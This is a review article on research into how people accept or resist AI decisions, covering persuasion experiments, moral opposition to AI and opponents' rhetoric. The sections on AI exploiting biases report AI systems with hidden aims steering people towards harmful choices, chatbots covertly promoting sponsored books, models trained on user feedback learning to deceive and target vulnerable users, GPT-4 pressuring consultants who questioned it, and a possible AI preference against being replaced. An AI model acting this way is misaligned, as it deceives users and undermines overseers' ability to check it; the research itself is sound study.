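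The researchers had expected conservatives to be more influenced by agreement, but in the first two experiments liberals were. However, the samples leaned left. A participant one standard deviation to the right of the average scored only about 4.6 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, so the experiments provide little evidence about committed conservatives. They also included no human investigator for comparison, and people might treat a human's verdict the same way.

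### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

A person can agree with an AI's recommendation but not its reasons, or with its reasons but not its recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated these two kinds of agreement. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them replies from three chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, people chose which chatbot they would want to ask. The example in the table is someone who values caring for others above achievement and must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation.

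| Chatbot matches the person's values in | Example of its advice | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

People favoured an argument from their own values for the opposite choice. This does not mean that they simply put reasons before decisions. The first two chatbots made the same recommendation for different reasons, and people chose them about equally often.

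Park and colleagues suggest that people wanted to consider an alternative. That would contrast with the flattery experiments, where people preferred an adviser that took their side. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and someone who values friendship may still want to stay home. The preference was also stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success. Most participants leaned towards concern for others, so the preferred chatbot often gave them an unselfish reason to do what suited them. Asking people what they wanted to do before showing them any advice would help separate these explanations.

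The preference disappeared when people chose a chatbot for new tasks without seeing what it would advise. People also became less willing to use any of the three chatbots as the chatbot's role grew. The share who refused all three was 12% for consulting a chatbot, 27% for letting it draft a message and 38% for letting it act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, but the drafting tasks involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical.

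### Moral conviction about AI

Some people oppose a use of AI regardless of what it decides. Psychologists define a moral conviction as a belief that something is "fundamentally right or wrong", according to *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a study of German attitudes to food technology. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examines how much these convictions explain resistance to AI.

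The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI and looked for three signs of moral opposition:

- Consequence insensitivity means opposing a use however much good or little harm it does.
- Quantity insensitivity means objecting to it however little of it there is.
- Universalism means thinking it wrong everywhere, including in societies that accept it.

Opposition ranged from 6% to 44% of people, depending on the use of AI, and most of these opponents showed the signs of moral opposition. If "most" means little more than half, moral opponents would be about 3% of all participants for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed. Moral opposition is therefore common among opponents but may be a minority view even for the most disputed uses.

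Most opponents said that they would not change their minds if AI proved safe and beneficial, but they may have overestimated how firm they would be when faced with real evidence. The researchers invited earlier participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI could benefit them. Each additional standard deviation of moral opposition was associated with 42% less AI use. The attitude evidently lasted, but it did not rule out all AI use. The result does not show that moral conviction caused the difference, since people who oppose AI may also have had less practice with it.

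Research discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's moral views across different uses of AI. The researchers take this as evidence of a general moral sentiment rather than separate judgements about risks and benefits, although opponents usually gave practical reasons. A summary quoted in the post concludes that someone who offers one weak objection after another is expressing a feeling.

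A single attitude could also come from a general belief, such as that AI companies cannot be trusted, and evidence could count for or against that belief. People may cite practical problems because they expect listeners to take those more seriously than a principle.

### Should a machine ever sentence anyone?

Suppose a woman believes that no machine should ever sentence anyone to prison, and says that no evidence of accuracy would change her mind. She would count as insensitive to consequences, but her objection is about legitimacy, or who has the right to punish. She might equally object to a private company sentencing people, however accurate it was, and few would call that a bias, because the merits of a decision include the soundness of the procedure. She is also asking for more than accountability, since she would still object if an official answered for every error. Oldemburgo de Mello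 (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that absolute moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is.

Some moral objections to AI depend on its accuracy. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* reports that people were less willing to let AI rate their moral character if they expected the rating to be inaccurate. They also underestimated how many others shared their moral profile, and thought AI was less accurate for unusual profiles. Correcting that underestimate might reduce their resistance, but it would not give people who object to machine sentencing regardless of its accuracy a reason to change their minds.

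If someone opposes AI sentencing on principle, the firmness of her view is not enough to show that she is biased. Researchers could check whether her principle distorts her view of the facts, for example by asking her to assess the methods of a study of a sentencing program. Her principle gives her no reason to rate the same methods lower when the study finds that the program does well than when it finds that the program does badly. If she rates them lower anyway, her moral view is affecting a factual judgement on which it has no bearing.

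They could also test whether she applies her stated reason consistently. If she says that defendants must be able to question whoever sentences them, she should also object to a human panel that meets in private and answers no questions. If her reason concerns the state's power to punish, it gives her no grounds for opposing AI-generated art, though she may have others.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Changing reasons is weaker evidence of this, because someone who moves to a second objection after the first is answered may have held both all along. Researchers could ask her to list every objection at the start, then describe a system that resolves them all. If she still refuses it and cannot say why, that would suggest her judgement did not rest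 on those reasons, though her intuition could still be right.

Finally, researchers could vary which defendant the machine sentences. If a participant objects when it jails a protester she admires, but not when it jails a man who defrauded her parents, she is judging the machine by whether she likes its decision.

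## How AI systems can exploit these biases

A company that wants people to accept its AI system's recommendations could use many of the influences described so far. It could lengthen the system's explanations, put an expert's name on them or have the system agree with its users. Flattery made people more eager to come back for more advice, but a reminder of God would probably have no effect, given the failed replications.

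A developer may design an AI system to exploit these biases to win acceptance. Training that rewards user approval may produce the same behaviour unintentionally, and a system might also influence people in pursuit of its own aim. Most of the evidence concerns systems instructed to persuade.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage the person's independence or the quality of their decision. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons. The definition does not require intent, so a chatbot's reply can be manipulative even if nobody planned it.

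It is hard to judge whether a true statement chosen for its emotional effect is manipulative. Suppose an insurance company's assistant truthfully tells a father of two that a customer his age died last month and left a family with no income. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. On this view, the assistant has manipulated the father only if it has misled him. El-Sayed and colleagues think manipulation can also mean taking advantage of someone's emotions without causing a false belief, but they accept that emotions can properly inform a rational decision.

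Fear for one's children is a relevant reason to buy life insurance, so the father's emotion does not make the story manipulative. It matters more whether the story helps him judge how much he needs the policy. If the assistant also tells him how many men like him die during the policy's term, he can weigh the story against the risk. The assistant exploits a bias if it leaves that figure out because one vivid death makes the risk feel larger. Simon's definition might cover that case too, since the father may end up with a false belief about his chances of dying. The two definitions clearly disagree only if he knows the odds and the story frightens him into ignoring them.

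If the assistant would tell the same story to a customer who has no dependants, it is using the story to sell policies whether or not people need them.

Many conversations mix the two kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. The client may benefit from exercising, but the shaming is still not a good reason to exercise.

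### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each person faced three decisions, and each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again.

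One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and a third had a hidden aim and a set of established manipulation tactics to use.

| | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
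| Switched to the best option, financial | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best option, emotional | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The figures for the first row are slightly different in the paper's abstract, at 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both versions.

Giving the assistant tactics as well as a hidden aim made no clear difference to people's choices, but with about 39 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The tactics may have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 11 people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant had tactics, compared with 5 when it had only the hidden aim. Most people still found both versions helpful.

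Participants had nothing at stake in these choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic task, in which 2,012 American eBook readers picked a book that they expected to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsorship had no bearing on whether a book would suit the reader.

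People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when an ordinary search engine put sponsored books at the top, and 26.8% when a chatbot merely displayed them first. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of these people reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, people chose sponsored books less often (40.7%), but even fewer noticed any bias.

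The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others by adding caveats and giving them short, flat descriptions. Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the researchers cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. If playing down the alternatives did sway people, that would help explain why so few noticed, since a dull description of a rival book contains nothing obviously false.

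The harm in this experiment was small. People were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a $1 bonus, regardless of which version they had used. Learning about the sponsorship reduced that willingness by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. Steering people at random among loans or medical treatments would do more damage, because a poor choice has more serious consequences.

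A sponsored assistant may also benefit from people's general beliefs about machines. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their views when told that AI had written them. These people considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Someone who assumes that a sponsored shopping assistant is less intent on persuading them is wrong about its purpose.

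### Counting attempts and successes

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which developed the model. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements.

Two groups talked to versions of the model that had a covert goal of moving them towards one position. The researchers told one version to use particular manipulative cues. They gave the other the same goal but no cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards. The researchers then measured whether people had changed their beliefs and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus on their investment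 plan.

An AI judge searched the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. At the lower rate, someone who received five replies would have about a 37% chance of seeing at least one cue (1 − 0.912⁵) if cues occurred independently. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the chance lower.

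Using more manipulative cues often did not make the AI more successful. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no clear difference between the two versions. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but was no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. It did reverse more views about health supplements.

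People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged others or cast doubt on people's surroundings. None of the cues had a clear link with behaviour. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these results do not prove that frightening people backfires.

Researchers therefore need to measure attempts at manipulation separately from their success. If they counted only cues, one version would look more than three times as manipulative as the other, although the two had similar effects on people's policy views. A count of changed minds would miss every failed attempt and include people whom the model had convinced with good arguments, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" and do not treat every changed mind as manipulation.

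Results from one setting may also not hold in another. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action on health and public policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less.

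### Information, tailoring and technique

A system may not need manipulative cues to be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on conversations between 19 language models and 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position out of 100 before and after the conversation.

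The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and another was to provide facts and evidence. Others suggested psychological techniques, such as telling stories, fitting the argument to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which involves drawing out people's own experiences. The researchers also tested personalisation, larger models and training aimed at persuasion.

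| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with only asking for persuasion | +2.29 |
| Using the next-best instruction, compared with only asking for persuasion | +1.37 |
| Using moral values or deep canvassing, compared with only asking for persuasion | Negative |
| Personalising the arguments | +0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.59 |
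| Choosing the replies that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.32 |

Models asked simply to persuade moved people by 8.34 points, and asking them for facts made them about 27% more persuasive. Personalisation added less than a fifth as much as asking for facts did, even though some versions used people's age, gender, politics and explanations of their views.

The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% across those using models that had received their developers' own training. These percentages describe differences between conditions, not the share of persuasion that information produced. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the average of 5.6 claims per conversation would account for only about 1.7 points of the average 9.4-point effect.

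The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training averaged 22.1 claims and had an effect of 15.9 points. Its 16.5 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points. The amount of information therefore seems to explain much of why some set-ups were more persuasive than others, but much less of why the conversations changed people's minds at all. This estimate is rough because the researchers varied the instructions and training, not the number of claims directly.

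Giving people information counts as rational persuasion only if the information is sound. In the most persuasive combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims, since telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

Accurate information can also be one-sided. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and how they divided a budget, even against their own party's position. Recognising the bias did little to protect people from it. The models influenced people mainly by framing the issues differently, for example as matters of security or of fairness.

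Psychological technique may matter more when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

The second experiment compared eight approaches. Providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Combining all the approaches, including emotional appeals, anticipated regret and making a specific plan to act, worked best, adding 23.7 points. Information alone achieved about two-thirds of that, so the other techniques helped but were not essential. These techniques are not always manipulative. The effect on signing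 was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and helping them plan to do something they already favour can respect their judgement.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With only 15 conditions, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result is a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but it does not establish that opinions and actions are unrelated.

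### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems had instructions to provide information, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The table shows how many points further the AI moved people's political views than each group of humans did.

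| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

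The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers restricted speed and length together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

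A large number of claims could persuade people for several reasons. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a bias similar to trusting longer explanations. They had trouble judging the content, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05).

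In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

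Reaching people is another obstacle. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If a campaign got 1% of the public to have such a conversation, average public opinion would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later. A campaign that reached undecided people, or talked to them repeatedly, might shift opinion more.

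Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not outperform professionals outside the laboratory, but warns that its persuasive ability is hard to measure. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring about shopping assistants like the one that promoted books, because most of that assistant's users did not notice the promotion.

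### Training that rewards approval

Developers can unintentionally train an AI system to manipulate people. If people give higher ratings to replies that flatter them, training on those ratings will tend to produce more flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) tested a more extreme version of this by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the simulated users to get good feedback.

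Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss, since a test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable ones. The experiment shows that this kind of training can teach models to manipulate users, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this has happened in commercial products.

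The political experiments offer a more indirect sign of unintended effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether user approval caused either change. When the researchers trained open models by selecting replies for persuasiveness alone, the share of accurate claims also fell, by about 2 percentage points, although nobody had asked the models to be inaccurate.

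AI systems can also pressure people who try to check their work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives a figure of 244 consultants, which presumably includes those who didn't try to check the answers.

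The researchers examined 4,339 prompts and found that the model often defended its original conclusion when it should have reconsidered. It first added more statistics and supporting information. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

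Defending a correct answer is reasonable, but a model that defends every answer is no more help to someone checking its work than one that always sounds certain. The model also used flattery while refusing to change its answer, though such a refusal may seem like the opposite of sycophancy. Both behaviours can lead a user to accept a bad answer.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". This explanation is plausible, but conversation records cannot show which part of a model's training produced its behaviour. A catalogue of the tactics GPT-4 used also doesn't show whether they worked. To measure the harm, researchers could randomly assign some consultants to a model that answers challenges neutrally, then compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models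 may respond differently.

### An aim of the system's own

A system could also try to influence people for an aim that neither its developer nor its users gave it. In their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues raise the concern that such a system could persuade the people responsible for auditing it, but they did not test this. In every experiment on deliberate influence, people supplied the aim, whether it was to sell a book, promote a harmful option or win support for a policy. Even the DeepMind model that was not told to manipulate people had a goal set by the researchers.

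Sabour and colleagues found that an assistant with a hidden aim could steer people without being given a list of tactics, so a system that acquired its own aim might not need special training in manipulation. Tests of persuasive ability cannot show whether systems do acquire such aims.

Researchers could look for signs that a model has an unjustified preference for itself by asking it to advise people on whether to replace it with a competitor, without telling it to favour either option. They would then ask for the same advice about two unrelated programs with identical costs and performance. If the model favoured the existing program only when that program was itself, the facts would not justify its preference. It might still have learned this preference from its developer's commercial training, which would be more likely if it also favoured the developer's other products over equally good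 competitors.

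## How opponents of AI can exploit these biases

Opponents of an AI decision can exploit many of the same biases as its supporters. These opponents may be campaigners, workers who fear for their jobs, rival advisers, politicians, or anyone trying to stop a system they think is dangerous. Most of the relevant experiments measured opinions of AI rather than whether people rejected its decisions.

### Which appeals bear on the merits

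Suppose a nurses' union wants a hospital to drop a program that decides which emergency patients see a doctor first. It could make any of these appeals:

| Appeal | Does it bear on the program's merits? |
|---|---|
| "It misses 4% of heart attacks" | Yes, if true |
| "Nobody answers for its mistakes" | Yes, because accountability is part of a sound procedure |
| "Another company's chatbot lied to a customer" | Only if the two systems share whatever caused the lie |
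| "Don't let a clanker decide who lives" | The insult doesn't, but the question of who should decide does |
| "The bishop is against it" | Only as far as the bishop's reasons or knowledge do |

The union's interest in protecting jobs is a good reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Opponents of AI can mislead people with facts that are true and relevant. Suppose a program misses 4% of heart attacks and nurses miss 7%. Dropping the program would mean three more missed cases in every hundred, but a nurses' union that opposed it could truthfully publicise each of the program's mistakes and never mention the nurses' rate. This might work well, since people who see an algorithm err often abandon it even when it outperforms the human alternative.

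### Blaming every AI for the failure of one

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one system's misconduct damages the reputation of others. Americans read about a human or AI office assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software for its work. They rated how likely the assistant's whole group was to act immorally, from 1 to 7.

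| Group | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (experiment 1, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (experiment 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (experiment 2, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (experiment 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage hurt both groups, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In the second, it hurt the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. The 1.10-point rise for AIs corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8, which is large for this field. Even after reading about the sabotage, people still thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly.

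Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. There may be good reasons for that. Someone who has known hundreds of people learns almost nothing about humanity from one saboteur, but one bad AI can tell them more about AI if they have used only two or three systems. Many AI products also run on the same model, so they can share its flaws. The union would have a fair point if the hospital's program shared a model with the one that failed, but an office chatbot's misconduct is much weaker evidence about a separate program that reads heart traces.

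Research by Longoni and colleagues, which Manoli and colleagues describe, is closer to real AI decisions. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, an algorithm's mistake in a government welfare programme lowered opinions of other algorithms more than a person's mistake lowered opinions of other people. Both teams used imaginary cases, and Manoli and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts. A campaign could use one scandal to make people refuse unrelated systems, but this is an inference from these results.

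### Stories about AI's future

Opponents can also try to change what people expect AI to become. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people in total. In one, 331 people in the UK read either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of AI's future. The optimistic account quoted experts predicting that AI would become far more intelligent than any human. In the pessimistic account, experts predicted that AI would not match human intelligence in the near or medium term, and described chatbots as repeating words without understanding them.

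| Rating of near-future AI (1 to 7) | Pessimistic account | Optimistic account | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 | 0.40 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 | 0.70 |

Calling AI stupid therefore has a drawback for its opponents, because it makes people fear AI less as well as trust it less. The pessimistic account might help a campaigner who wants people to distrust a hospital program, but it would probably hurt one who wants a ban on very powerful systems. No participants read a neutral account, so the study cannot show which of the two accounts changed people's views. The pessimistic account is also outdated, and an opponent who repeated it today would misinform people about what AI can do.

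It is reasonable to believe experts about how intelligent AI will be, but riskier to conclude that a more intelligent system will be more moral. In a later study, Myers and Everett defined intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. When people read that an AI had become much better at this, they expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair (*d* = 1.07).

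According to the orthogonality thesis, an idea from AI safety research, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to fit human moral views better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. An opponent who wants to question a system's morals on the merits should therefore ask how its developer trained and tested it, since intelligence alone is poor evidence of a system's morals.

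### Warnings of catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how serious warnings about AI affect readers' views of it. They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

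Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not. For confidence in safety testing, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was about 37. Bayes factors measure how strong the evidence of a change is, not how big the change was. The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed, although the articles dealt with catastrophe.

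The safety testing result is weaker than its ratio suggests. People answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, in a fixed order, so the change in questions could have caused some of the shift. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, but people who have just read three alarming articles can easily guess why a researcher is asking it again. Hou and colleagues did not follow up with participants or ask whether they supported particular regulations.

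They also gave 718 other people neutral articles that described AI either in humanlike terms, such as saying that models "think", or in more mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to people's views. In this study at least, the articles' claims about AI seem to have mattered more than their vocabulary.

Outside a survey, most people can ignore a warning. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests how much this could matter. Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved political attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. The experiment measured political views rather than views of AI, and the covert chatbot also used a different approach. But people can ignore a campaign leaflet too, since they are not paid to finish it. The effects of the persuasive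 political conversations described earlier also mostly faded within months.

Warnings about catastrophe are relevant to whether companies should build more powerful systems, but they have little bearing on whether an existing hospital program puts patients in the right order.

### Hostile names

Some opponents call AI systems "clankers" and their output "slop". *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and classed 30.0% of their posts as toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable), compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Both sides were abusive, and in communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose it.

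These figures measure how common abuse is, but not whether it changes anyone's mind about an AI decision. Even fairly neutral names can affect trust in a system that evaluates workers, so a hostile name might too. It might also make the speaker look unserious. Researchers could test this by showing people the same recommendation from either a "triage program" or a "clanker", giving both the same accuracy, and recording how often people follow it.

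"Slop" can be a real criticism. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed how Reddit users use the word and found that it refers partly to defects in the content itself. Scientific American argues that the word helps people single out bad work when they use it correctly, but that much AI work made with human guidance does not deserve it. If a nurse calls a recommendation slop because it contradicts the patient's chart, her colleagues can check the chart, but they have nothing to check if her only reason is that a program wrote it.

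### Accusing people of using AI

Opponents can also use people's dislike of AI to discredit human work. A minister who receives an embarrassing report on prison safety might say that a chatbot wrote it. In the experiment closest to this case, described in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), all the texts were human-written, but the researchers presented some as the work of an AI or of a person with AI help. Participants felt more negatively about creators they believed had used AI.

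A good reputation offers limited protection against the penalty for suspected AI use. FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* describes research in which even the reputation of film composer Hans Zimmer suffered when people believed he had used AI. The penalty can also be hard to remove. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which readers enjoyed the same creative writing less if they thought AI was involved, and presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably help.

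Other experiments found no such penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a very short story labelled as human-written, AI-written or neither. The label did not change average ratings, although people thought the "human" stories had taken far longer to write. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that attributing a message about a public policy to AI did not make it less persuasive. The minister's accusation might therefore damage the inspectors' reputation without making their findings less convincing, but no one in these experiments judged an official report.

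Accusations that a text is AI-generated are often unreliable. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which people identified AI-written personal profiles only 50% to 52% of the time, though people who use AI for writing every day can do much better. Dibia also examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that 4.4% alleged AI authorship. Some reviewers had specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) argues that people increasingly make these accusations to show which group they belong to and to keep others out.

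False accusations of AI use can do serious harm. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes a $2 million book deal that collapsed amid rumours of AI use, which the author denied. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), 10% of US teenagers in a 2023 survey said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

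### A pope's arguments and a pope's authority

In June 2024, Pope Francis told leaders at the G7 summit that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He also discussed programs that help judges decide whether prisoners can serve their sentences at home. He warned that the data they use may contain prejudices, and said that people can change in surprising ways that a machine cannot take into account.

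The warning about prejudice is relevant to the merits, and researchers can test it by comparing a program's errors across ethnic groups. The point about change is also relevant, but it supports using judges only if they are better than the program at predicting which prisoners will change. The statement about killing, like the earlier objection to machine sentencing, is about who has the right to decide, so a low error rate would not answer it.

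These arguments would be just as good if a stranger had made them. A pope's office is no evidence of how often a program misjudges prisoners, though a Catholic may have reason to give his moral judgement extra weight. Researchers could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker by attributing the same argument to a pope, a criminologist or nobody, and telling a fourth group only that the pope opposes the program.

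The idea that a religious leader's name alone would make people refuse an AI decision is a guess until an experiment tests it. Research on God salience doesn't support it, because the original effect was that thinking about God made people more accepting of AI, and even that effect failed to replicate.

### Using bias against a manipulative system

Some of the AI systems that people oppose are themselves manipulative. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed comments that undisclosed AI accounts posted in a Reddit debating forum during an experiment by outside researchers. Nearly all the comments included some claim to authority, and most also contained triggers for cognitive biases, such as the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

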